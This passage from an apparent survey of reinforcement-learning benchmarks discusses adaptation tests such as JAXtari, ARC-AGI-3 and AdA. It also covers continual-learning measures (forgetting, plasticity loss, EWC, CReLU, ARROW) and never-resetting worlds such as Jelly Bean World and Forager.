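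They also trained PPO on the original and rewritten versions of 15 games, including Pong, Skiing, Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge. The learning curves were similar, and the final scores were of the same order of magnitude. Agents also found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist. These results make JAXtari useful for studying how agents learn, but they don't make its scores interchangeable with ALE scores. Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences in timing and collisions may remain, and that a trained agent can't be expected to transfer directly between the two versions.

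The main practical gain is speed. JAXtari runs at least a million steps a second on one graphics processor, while the fastest version of the ALE tested reached at most 360,000 on a machine with 128 processor cores. Training PPO for 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes from pixels and eight from lists of objects. Controls that require training new agents on many variations, as some of those above do, are therefore much faster to run than before.

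Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on the 15 standard games and tested them on modified versions. Most scores fell, including in some simplified versions and in versions that changed only an object's appearance, though a few rose. The researchers had turned sticky actions off, so some of the drop may come from agents having partly memorised a sequence of moves.

The modifications also differ in what they can show about an agent. One change to Bank Heist subtracts 500 points when the player blows up a police car. An agent with learning switched off can't discover this penalty, so a lower score doesn't show whether it understood the original game. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some changes alter the objective or the best policy, and recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and reward separately.

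### Scoring the learning itself

HackAtari and JAXtari can show that an agent fails when a game changes, but their standard tests end before the agent has a chance to recover. A test of adaptation has to let the agent keep learning while it is being tested.

This doesn't necessarily require changing the network's weights. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe agents whose policy has the form

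$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t),$$

where the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the context $C_t$ holds evidence from earlier play, such as previous attempts, rewards or notes. The agent improves because it has more evidence to act on. It learns during the test in much the way a person learns the rules of an unfamiliar board game within an afternoon.

An early large-scale example was AdA, an agent from DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained it in XLand, a 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Objects could turn into other objects when they touched, and the agent had to discover the rules by experiment. AdA got several attempts at each task. The world was reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory of the earlier ones.

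The team could therefore measure how much AdA's score rose from one attempt to the next. On 30 hand-designed tasks that it had not seen in training, AdA improved at about the same pace as human players. This improvement was evidence of adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation, which would have shown up as a high score on the first attempt. The tasks came from the same kind of world as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how AdA would cope with an entirely different game.

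### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 as part of Chollet's ARC-AGI series, applies a similar idea to games that are meant to be unfamiliar to both the agent and its developers. Each game is turn-based and appears on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the actions do. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unknown environments, later levels recombine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones on which the organisers test models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

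The score depends on how efficiently the player learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines action efficiency as the number of turns a player needs to solve an environment "upon first contact with it". The organisers compare this number with that of people who are also playing for the first time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the human baseline for each level is the upper median of the players' action counts. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the agent needs a larger number, $a$, its score for the level is

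$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If the baseline is 30 actions, an agent that takes 60 scores 25%, and one that takes 300 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An agent that solved some levels slowly can therefore get a very low total.

Exploration lowers an agent's score under this rule. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that players can restart the current level at any time, but that the restart counts as an action. An agent that acts at random until something happens, as many Atari agents do at first, would score close to zero even if it eventually solved every level.

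*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that data, time, computation and risk are all resources, but it counts only actions, a choice it calls "opinionated". The games wait while the agent computes, so the test reveals little about how well agents adapt under time pressure, which most Atari games require.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. In spring 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Its list of results then shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

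ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules it discovered in its own compact notation and used them to track the game and plan its moves. By the benchmark designers' standard, the best models now learn these games at least as efficiently as people.

The scores also depend heavily on how much of its earlier thinking a model can keep. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% under the standard set-up, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard scores for three later models. The table sets all four beside the highest scores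 on ARC Prize's list:

| Model | Standard set-up | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had already pointed out the effect in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up. The standard scores therefore confound memory with adaptation, much as scores on Montezuma's Revenge confound memory with exploration. In ARC-AGI-3, though, researchers can measure the effect of memory by changing it while keeping the model and games the same.

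The competition tests smaller systems that run without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. It does not train its network on the test games. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56% on the private games in the results announced on 4 December.

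These are language models with a great deal of general knowledge, so their success doesn't show that agents like DQN or PPO can adapt, only that the failures in HackAtari are not a limit on AI systems in general. Developers know the format of ARC-AGI-3 and can practise on the public games, so some of the rise since spring may reflect preparation for this kind of puzzle. They can't prepare for specific hidden games, though, as they can for the games in the Atari benchmark.

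ARC-AGI-3 still doesn't fully test how an agent adapts when a familiar game changes. Its later levels build on the rules of earlier ones, so a player can mostly keep trusting what it has learned. Run and Ding point out that once the world changes, some of the evidence an agent has collected becomes misleading, and that success on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show whether the agent can tell which evidence to discount. A Pong agent whose opponent starts standing still halfway through a session has to notice the change and stop relying on a cue that used to work.

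Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after such a change, how much outdated evidence harms it, and whether it can reuse old knowledge if the earlier conditions return. If the agent adapts by changing its weights, the last test would also reveal what Meinert and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, where learning the new version damages the ability to play the old one.

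## Lifelong learning tested on sequences of games

An agent that has to keep learning can suffer both catastrophic forgetting of old skills and *loss of plasticity*, a decline over long training in its network's ability to learn anything new. A standard Atari run uses only one game, so the agent has no earlier game to forget or later one to learn. To look for these failures, researchers train one agent on several games in turn, keeping the same network throughout. This set-up can also measure *forward transfer*, the effect of earlier tasks on how well the agent learns later ones.

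### Measuring the two failures

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, give a formula for each measure. An agent trains on $N$ tasks for $\Delta$ steps each, so the sequence ends at $T = N\Delta$. If $p_i(t)$ is its success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, its average performance at the end is

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(T).$$

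Forgetting is the drop between the end of training on a task and the end of the sequence:

$$F_i = p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T).$$

For forward transfer, let $A_i$ be the agent's average success rate on task $i$ while it trains on it, and $A_i^b$ the same average for a new agent that trains on that task alone. Then

$$FT_i = \frac{A_i - A_i^b}{1 - A_i^b}.$$

Suppose two agents each train on three tasks, and a new agent would average 0.6 while learning any of them:

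| | Forgetful agent | Rigid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success after training on each task | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Success at the end of the sequence | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Average during training on each task | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Final average performance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average forgetting | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average forward transfer | 0 | −0.75 |

Both agents finish with an average of 0.5. The forgetful agent learns every task as well as a new agent would and then loses most of what it learned. The rigid agent loses nothing but hardly learns the third task.

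Observing negative transfer isn't enough to identify its cause. The network may have lost plasticity, a method for protecting old skills may be hindering new learning, or the agent may be exploring poorly. Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that some benchmarks measure forgetting from the best score so far instead of the score at the end of training, and some count an improvement as zero forgetting.

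### Elastic weight consolidation and CORA

In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) and tested it on ten randomly chosen Atari games. After the agent has learned a task, EWC estimates how much each weight in the network matters to it. During the next task, the agent minimises

$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_j I_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary training error, $\theta_j$ is a weight, $\theta_j^*$ is its value after the old task, $I_j$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights become expensive to change, and the others stay free for new learning.

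Later studies settled on a sequence of six games: Space Invaders, Krull, Beam Rider, Hero, Star Gunner and Ms. Pac-Man. Agents played each for 50 million frames and went through the sequence five times, for 1.5 billion frames in all. Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, a collection of benchmarks and methods for continual learning, could afford only two rounds, which took about 129 hours per run. They compared the ordinary IMPALA agent with four methods built on top of it:

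| Method | How it protects old skills | Forgetting | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | It has no protection | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Online EWC | Keeps one running penalty for all past games | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Progress & Compress | Learns in one network, then merges the result into another | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| CLEAR | Trains on stored play from earlier games | 1.1 | 0.1 |

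The numbers are on CORA's scale, which multiplies normalised changes in score by ten. EWC forgot the least, but much like the rigid agent in the example, it retained the early games and failed to learn the later ones, so it had less to forget. CLEAR remembered and learned better than the other methods. Powers and colleagues followed earlier work in leaving sticky actions off, so part of what an agent retained could have been a memorised sequence of moves.

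They found almost no transfer and attributed this to the games being too different. However, they measured transfer by comparing an agent's score on a game before it had trained on that game with a random player's score. This zero-shot measure would miss an agent that started badly but then learned quickly. Measuring the speed of learning would have required a separate run on each game, roughly doubling the computation.

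### Returning to a game after a long absence

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed a test that helps separate the two failures. In their Switching ALE, a Rainbow agent plays five or ten games in a fixed cycle, usually for 20 million frames at a time, and keeps its weights and stored experience when the game changes. With ten games, the agent returns to each game after 180 million frames of playing the others. Its store holds only the latest million frames, so it has no old play of that game left to train on.

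They compared Rainbow with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch between games but always learns as well as a new agent. They did not need to run this agent, because they could repeat the learning curve from Rainbow's first visit. If Rainbow merely forgot what it had learned, it would match that curve on every return. If Rainbow does worse, its earlier training has made it a poorer learner than an untrained network.

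Rainbow did worse. In most of the five games, it learned more slowly each time it returned and finished with a lower score, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. Abbas and colleagues saw the same decline with ten games, with shorter and longer visits, and with DQN. Some experiments took 50 days, which limited them to five runs per curve, and they present the results as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always do.

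On the tenth visit to Alien, Rainbow's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. Rainbow's prediction errors were still large, but it learned little from them because fewer than 1% of the units in its later layers were still active. These units use ReLU, which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero passes no learning signal back to its incoming weights.

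Abbas and colleagues replaced this rule with *concatenated ReLU*:

$$\text{CReLU}(x) = [\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(-x)].$$

For an input of −3, ReLU gives 0, while CReLU gives 0 and 3, so one of CReLU's two outputs is almost always nonzero. With CReLU, Rainbow kept or improved its performance on later visits to all five games. CReLU made little difference when an agent trained on a single game, so it probably helped by preserving plasticity rather than by making Rainbow better in general. It also did not change Rainbow's exploration method, so poor exploration is a less likely cause of the original decline.

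The improved agent still forgot each game between visits and had to learn it again every time. In most games, it fell further and further behind an agent that played only that game without interruption. The exceptions were Atlantis and Boxing, which an agent can learn to play well within a single visit.

Milder changes, such as switching between modes of one game, did less damage, but the effect varied unpredictably from game to game. Rainbow also lost plasticity when it cycled through ten modes of Breakout. In Freeway, it did better on later visits to a mode than on earlier ones, and in Space Invaders it had trouble with only one mode. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) applies the repeating design outside Atari by cycling one PPO agent through four simulated bodies that it must learn to move.

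### ARROW and DreamerV3

Another way to reduce forgetting is to keep a fair sample of old experience. Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARROW* by changing what the world-model agent DreamerV3 stores. Their version of DreamerV3 keeps its latest 524,288 observations. ARROW uses the same amount of space but fills half with recent play and half with a random sample of everything so far. To choose the random sample, it gives each chunk of 512 observations a random number and keeps the chunks with the highest numbers, so old and new chunks have the same chance of being kept.

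The agents played Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Frostbite, Seaquest and Enduro with sticky actions, training for about 1.5 million frames on each game. About a third of the way into each new game, DreamerV3 had discarded all observations of the previous game from its replay buffer. At the end of the sequence, the half of ARROW's buffer that keeps a random sample still held around 44,000 observations from each game.

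| Median of five runs | ARROW | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, original order | 0.115 | 2.263 |
| Forgetting, reverse order | 0.264 | 0.893 |
| Forward transfer, original order | −0.190 | 0.612 |
| Forward transfer, reverse order | −0.092 | −0.299 |
| Final average, original order | 0.553 | −0.029 |
| Final average, reverse order | 0.811 | 0.012 |

Forgetting and the final average are on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the reference score, which ARROW reaches when it trains on a game alone. DreamerV3 finished both sequences playing about as well as a random player on average, which is strong evidence that it forgot. The twentyfold difference in forgetting in the original order is less informative, because DreamerV3 could lose 2.263 only after climbing to more than twice the reference score on average, helped by unusually high scores in Frostbite. In the reverse order, ARROW's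 runs varied a great deal, and the upper quartile of its forgetting, 1.012, was worse than DreamerV3's median.

A third agent, which had no world model, had a forgetting score of only 0.192 in the original game order, but it had barely learned the games.

DreamerV3 had much better forward transfer than ARROW in one order and worse in the other, so these results don't show which agent is better at reusing what it has learned. The results were more consistent across orders when Alyahya and colleagues used six versions of CoinRun that differed in appearance and camera movement. Both agents had positive transfer in both orders, and DreamerV3 had more in each. ARROW forgot less, but in the original order DreamerV3 finished with the higher average, 0.847 against 0.672.

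The agents were not told which game they were playing, but Alyahya and colleagues set a reward scale for each Atari game in advance, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing, based on separate training runs. Without this scaling, the games with large scores would have dominated learning. Choosing the scales required knowing beforehand which games the agents would play.

### What a sequence of games can test

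Unrelated games work well for measuring retention. Playing Boxing gives an agent no practice at Ms. Pac-Man, so an agent that can still play Ms. Pac-Man after training on Boxing must have kept the skill. But the same lack of overlap makes low transfer hard to interpret, as in the earlier example of Pong and Breakout.

The changes are also of a narrow kind, since one game abruptly replaces another on a fixed schedule and the new screen makes the switch obvious. Run and Ding distinguish abrupt switches from gradual drift, and visible changes from hidden ones. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside conditions, new goals and unfamiliar situations. In a ride-hailing service, for instance, sending a driver across town changes which drivers are available for the next request.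 An Atari agent's actions don't affect which game comes next.

Some methods are given information that they would not get in the real world. EWC has to know when a task ends so that it can estimate which weights mattered. Others also have to know which task they are facing. Meinert and colleagues treat these as separate advantages, because an agent can use a task's identity to decide how to behave and a task boundary to decide when to consolidate what it has learned. Abbas and colleagues gave their Rainbow agent neither kind of information.

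Every game in the sequence still resets when the agent loses its last life. Meinert and colleagues note that a reset can replenish resources or rescue an agent from a bad position, so its mistakes have no lasting consequences. They also warn that an agent can appear to remember well by replaying all its past experience or by using a separate network for each task. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that a continual learner must work within limits on memory and computation. Comparing ARROW and DreamerV3 with equal storage enforces one such limit.

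A repeating cycle of games also may not require lifelong learning at all. Behdin and colleagues call a problem continual only if the best agents never stop learning. Lee and colleagues' multi-game network suggests that a large enough network could learn all the games in a ten-game cycle and then stop. By that definition, forgetting and loss of plasticity are difficulties with particular learning methods and don't make a problem continual. Switching between games can expose those difficulties, but it doesn't show how an agent would cope in a world it could never finish learning about.

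### Tuning over a whole lifetime

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, object to how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, of which DQN has more than 14. Researchers usually try many combinations, run each for the full length of the experiment and report the best. If a high learning rate works well at first but ruins the network later, they see this in the full run and choose a lower one.

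A deployed agent has only one lifetime. The operators of a water-treatment plant can't run it for ten years, see what went wrong and start again. Tuning an agent over its whole lifetime gives it information about its future that a deployed agent wouldn't have, including how long it will run and what changes it will face.

Mesbahi and colleagues propose that researchers use only the first $k$ per cent of an experiment's $n$ steps to compare settings. They then fix the settings and run the agent for all $n$ steps.

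The first test used DQN in a simple game of catching falling objects, in which two parts of the observation swap places every 10,000 steps. The agent's lifetime was 10 million steps and $k$ was 1, so the tuning period included only ten of about a thousand swaps. The agent learned quickly during the tuning period, but its performance then collapsed. Tuning on this short period had led to a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the full lifetime led to 0.0001.

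DQN also collapsed in a continuing version of pole balancing, where the rules never change. So even in a stable environment, the settings that are best for the start of an agent's long life can be wrong for the rest of it. Performance improved as Mesbahi and colleagues used more of the agent's lifetime for tuning.

Remedies for loss of plasticity often helped, but none was reliable. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the activity within each layer of the network, consistently did well in pole balancing but failed in Jelly Bean World, an endless grid world where the researchers set $k$ at 20. A penalty for moving weights away from their initial values worked best there, but it made another agent worse at controlling a simulated four-legged robot that had to switch from walking to running.

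The choice of $k$ is partly a judgement about what designers can know. Mesbahi and colleagues used 20% in Jelly Bean World so that the tuning period would include both reward rules that alternate there. A limit of 1% may be stricter than what real designers face, since many can first test an agent in a simulator or on past records, although they still can't test it on the experience it will actually have.

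These experiments didn't include Atari, but the argument affects how to read the Atari results. Abbas and colleagues used a Rainbow agent that other researchers had tuned for ordinary Atari games, and they did not retune it when they added CReLU. Different settings might have reduced the loss of plasticity, but finding them by repeating the full two-billion-frame experiment would have been the kind of tuning that Mesbahi and colleagues reject.

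### Sequences of related tasks

Continual World addresses the lack of overlap between Atari games by using ten tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as hammering, closing a tap and pushing an object past a wall. It repeats them to make a sequence of 20, and the agent trains on each task for a million steps. A full sequence takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine without a graphics processor.

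Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much training on each task helped with each of the others. For every task in the sequence, they took the largest benefit available from any earlier task, then averaged these benefits to get a reference value of 0.46. An agent that remembered everything useful should reach at least that value, and could exceed it by combining knowledge from several tasks. The Atari sequences have no comparable reference value.

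| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

An agent with no protection against forgetting transferred as well as any other but forgot nearly everything. EWC prevented forgetting but learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh agent. PackNet, which reserves and freezes part of the network for each task, had the best final average, but its transfer was less than half the reference value. Replay, which had worked well for CLEAR on Atari, did very badly here. The best method for one kind of sequence may therefore be a poor choice for another.

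When the ten tasks were repeated, transfer fell from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet and from 0.32 to 0.08 for the unprotected agent, even though repetition should have made the tasks easier. Wołczyk and colleagues also tried sequences of three tasks in which the first was good preparation for the third. An unhelpful second task reduced the benefit, even for methods designed to prevent forgetting. Forgetting can thus slow new learning as well as damage old skills.

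Low transfer is meaningful in Continual World because its tasks are related, but the benchmark still has most of the other faults. The tasks change abruptly, and every episode resets the scene. The agent observes 12 numbers that don't reveal which task it faces, so the benchmark tells it the task and gives it a separate output layer for each one. PackNet also needs to know the number of tasks in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues chose their settings by final average performance across the tasks, which means they tuned over the agent's whole lifetime.

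The tasks also were not created independently of researchers, as commercial games were. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) reports that the robot suite Continual World originally used had faults in its reward function, which its developers later corrected. Castro fears this kind of mistake when researchers write both the task and the reward.

COOM, a 2023 benchmark based on the first-person shooter Doom, gives the agent images instead of a short list of numbers. Some of its sequences change the appearance of one scenario, and others change the objective. The images contain clues to the task that Continual World's observations lack, but the tasks still change at set times and consist of episodes. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) addresses the small number of tasks. It simulates a wheeled robot and a robotic arm, and produces many line-following and object-pushing tasks by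 varying their appearance and layout. Longer sequences of this kind would make it harder for an agent to succeed by setting aside part of its network for each task.

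## Lifelong learning in worlds that never reset

Researchers have tried to define which problems require an agent to keep learning for as long as it acts, and have built worlds without tasks, episodes or resets to study such learning.

### The best agents never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues took their idea of a continual problem, one in which the best agents never stop learning, from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023). Most of the mathematics goes into saying what "stop" means:

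1. *Choose a basis.* This is a set $\Lambda_B$ of fixed ways to behave. For an agent with a neural network of a certain size, the natural basis has one member for each possible setting of the weights.
2. *Describe learning as switching.* After each history $h$ of actions and observations, a learning rule $\sigma$ picks a member of the basis. The agent $\lambda$ then acts as that member would, so $\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$.
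3. *Look for an end to the switching.* The agent has stopped learning if, after some history $h$, it behaves like a single member $\lambda_B$ for ever. In symbols, $\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh')$ for every possible continuation $h'$.

An agent that never reaches this point is a continual learner. A problem is continual if every agent with the best possible performance is a continual learner.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with ten small grid worlds that differ in their walls and rewards. At each step, there is a 0.1% chance that the current world is replaced by another, so the world changes about every 1,000 steps. The agent sees its position but not which world it is in, and each world has a different best policy. Q-learning, the method DQN builds on, earned more reward with a constant learning rate than with one that shrank to zero.

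Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis. If the basis contains networks with memory, one fixed network might use recent rewards to identify which grid world is active and change its behaviour without changing its weights. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that any definition of learning needs such a reference point, and that in practice the available hardware and the design of the network narrow the choice. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can call a benchmark continual without saying for which agents.

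### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think such problems are common. Their *big world hypothesis* is that in many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy (summarised by Amii, 2023). Such an agent may do better to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in than to search for one policy that works everywhere.

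According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect the hypothesis to hold even as computers improve, partly because more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to model. The paper also describes a rival view, the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that large models tend to converge on a shared picture of reality. If this view is right, an agent trained on rich enough simulations might cope with the real world immediately, and methods for lifelong learning would matter less.

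A benchmark can only imitate a big world, and *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing synthetic environments do this poorly. Behdin and colleagues build on that paper's proposal and want a simulator in which a larger agent always does better, so that no finite agent could finish learning. Keeping the world small and restricting the agent takes less computation, but *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) objects that such restrictions can be ad hoc.

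### Is Atari a big world?

By this standard, Atari is tiny. Tang and colleagues compare the console's 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes of game code with DQN's more than 1.7 million adjustable weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 6.8 megabytes, roughly 50,000 times the console's working memory.

The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. A memory of 128 bytes can hold $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, different patterns, and no network could store a separate action for each. But a network only needs weights that handle the situations that come up in play. The high scores of trained networks suggest that good weights exist for many games.

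The standard games also give an agent little reason to keep learning, because the rules stay the same and every episode ends with a return to the start. But resets alone don't rule out continual reinforcement learning, since Abel and colleagues' definition also covers problems with episodes.

An agent can benefit from learning indefinitely even in a fixed world if it is too small to model the whole world or can't see enough of it. Suppose an agent without memory wanders between two regions that look the same. Pressing a red button earns a point in one region, and pressing a blue button earns a point in the other. The agent spends about 1,000 steps in each region before crossing. If it uses a fixed policy, it will be right half the time. If it keeps learning and needs 50 steps to switch buttons after each crossing, it will be right about 95% of the time. The world's rules stay the same, but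 to the agent they appear to change at every crossing.

Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result in which Sutton, Koop and Silver showed that *tracking*, or constant readjustment, can beat settling on one solution even in an unchanging environment. Checkers is at the other extreme, because programmers have solved the game and more learning can't improve the results of a program that already plays it perfectly.

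Atari lies somewhere between these cases. A network too small to handle both the early and late levels of a game might benefit from readjusting as it played. A larger network or a better memory might remove the need. Scores don't show whether DQN benefits from this, but researchers could find out by stopping learning in a copy of the agent and comparing it with the original over a long period. The designers of two of the worlds described below ran this comparison.

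### Jelly Bean World

Platanios and colleagues built Jelly Bean World to study agents that live in a single world and may not restart it or bring in experience from another. The world is an endless grid containing jelly beans, bananas, onions, trees and walls. As the agent approaches new areas, the software generates them in square patches, which are 64 cells wide in the main experiments.

The positions of the items follow a pattern that an agent could learn. If $I_i$ is an item of a certain type in a certain cell, the probability of a whole arrangement is

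$$p(I) \propto \exp\Bigl\{\sum_i f(I_i) + \sum_{i,j} g(I_i, I_j)\Bigr\}.$$

The function $f$ controls how common each type of item is, and $g$ makes pairs of items attract or repel each other. In the main experiments, jelly beans tend to lie near bananas, walls form straight lines, and rare truffles grow among the trees. An agent that has learned these patterns can make a good guess about where to find jelly beans it can't yet see.

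The agent has two senses. It sees the cells around it up to a set distance, and researchers can narrow its field of view or let walls block it. It also smells a mixture of scents in its own cell. The scent in cell $(x, y)$ at time $t$ is

$$S^t_{x,y} = C^t_{x,y} + \lambda S^{t-1}_{x,y} + \alpha\bigl(S^{t-1}_{x-1,y} + S^{t-1}_{x+1,y} + S^{t-1}_{x,y-1} + S^{t-1}_{x,y+1}\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the scent of whatever is in the cell now. With the usual values, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.14$, a cell keeps 40% of its scent at each step and passes 14% to each of its four neighbours. That preserves 96% of the total, so smells travel far beyond the agent's sight. But they also mix, and they pass through walls, so a strong smell may lead the agent into a dead end.

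A *reward schedule* determines what the agent should do and when. For example, a reward function might give a point for each jelly bean and subtract one for each onion. The schedule can keep this function forever, switch through a list of functions in order, or repeat a cycle of them. Researchers can also make some items depend on others, such as by letting the agent collect wood only if it has an axe.

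Platanios and colleagues compare Jelly Bean World with other environments on six properties. They note that Atari games end when the player wins or loses, keep the same mechanics throughout, have one fixed reward function each and offer only video frames. They also note that researchers can't adjust the games' complexity and that agents are slow to train on them. HackAtari and JAXtari have since partly addressed the lack of adjustability. Platanios and colleagues chose the six properties themselves, so it isn't surprising that Jelly Bean World has all of them. Still, its lack of endings and its changing rewards are real differences that bear directly on lifelong learning.

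Their experiments trained agents with PPO, using a recurrent network for memory, and measured reward per step over a moving window of 100,000 steps. With a fixed reward for collecting jelly beans and avoiding onions, the agents improved for about a million steps, then declined and eventually collected nothing. Some stayed in an area they had already emptied of jelly beans, and others turned on the spot. In an Atari game, the next reset would have gotten them unstuck by returning them to the start.

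In a second experiment, the rewards for jelly beans and onions swapped every 100,000 steps. The agents learned each task from scratch after every swap and eventually could learn neither. In a separate test, agents that first learned only to collect jelly beans later learned the full task faster than agents that trained on it from the beginning, although both groups ended at a similar level of performance.

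The third set of experiments varied which senses the agents had. Agents with sight alone did better than agents with both sight and scent, even though scent carried extra information. In a simpler world with no walls and a shorter range of vision, agents with scent alone did best. The networks evidently had trouble combining sight and scent, which a benchmark with one kind of input couldn't have revealed.

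Tang and colleagues later found that agents do not always collapse in a world without resets. They ran DQN for 10 million steps in a version of Jelly Bean World with jelly beans and onions scattered evenly. It reached about the level of a simple program that walks to the nearest visible jelly bean, with no obvious decline afterwards. The even supply of food may have made it harder for the agent to get stuck, so the original result still shows that a world without resets can trap an agent.

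Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used Jelly Bean World to test reward changes that recur, so that what an agent learned earlier becomes useful again. Their agent, PT-DQN, adds together two estimates of future reward:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{permanent}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{transient}}(s,a).$$

Anand and Precup split an agent's value function into a transient part, which learns quickly and fades, and a permanent part, which slowly absorbs what the transient part has learned. The permanent part should therefore keep whatever stays true as the environment changes. They reported better performance than with ordinary DQN.

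Tang and colleagues know of only two other papers that have used Jelly Bean World, one by Anand and Precup and a study of tuning by Mesbahi and colleagues. They suspect the reason is the time and memory it needs, because the software must store every patch it generates. In their test, 10 million steps took 5.7 hours and 13.2 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, 100 million steps would need about 130 gigabytes. The test agent always walked in the same direction, which is close to the worst case, but an agent that is good at finding new places will come close to it too. The better an agent explores, the more memory the software uses and the slower it runs.

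### Forager

Tang and colleagues designed Forager to pose similar problems with much less computing time and memory. The agent collects mushrooms on a grid whose opposite edges connect, so it can keep going forever while the map and the memory needed stay the same size. On the same machine, 10 million steps took about a minute and used about 0.1 gigabytes of memory.

In one experiment, Tang and colleagues varied how far the agent could see. Morels on the left of the map were worth 30 points but grew back slowly. On the right, oyster mushrooms were worth 1 point and deathcaps −1, and both grew back quickly. The best plan is to eat oyster mushrooms and cross over whenever the morels return. With a wide view, DQN did this almost as well as a search program that could see the whole map. With a view seven cells across, it stayed with the oyster mushrooms and rarely visited the morels. With a view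 of three or five cells, it wandered and did worse than the search programs.

This experiment tests memory but doesn't require endless learning, since the rules stay the same. A second one adds hidden reward changes. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in both halves of the map, and their values switch every 250,000 steps:

| | Top, purple | Top, orange | Bottom, purple | Bottom, orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
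| First phase | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Second phase | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

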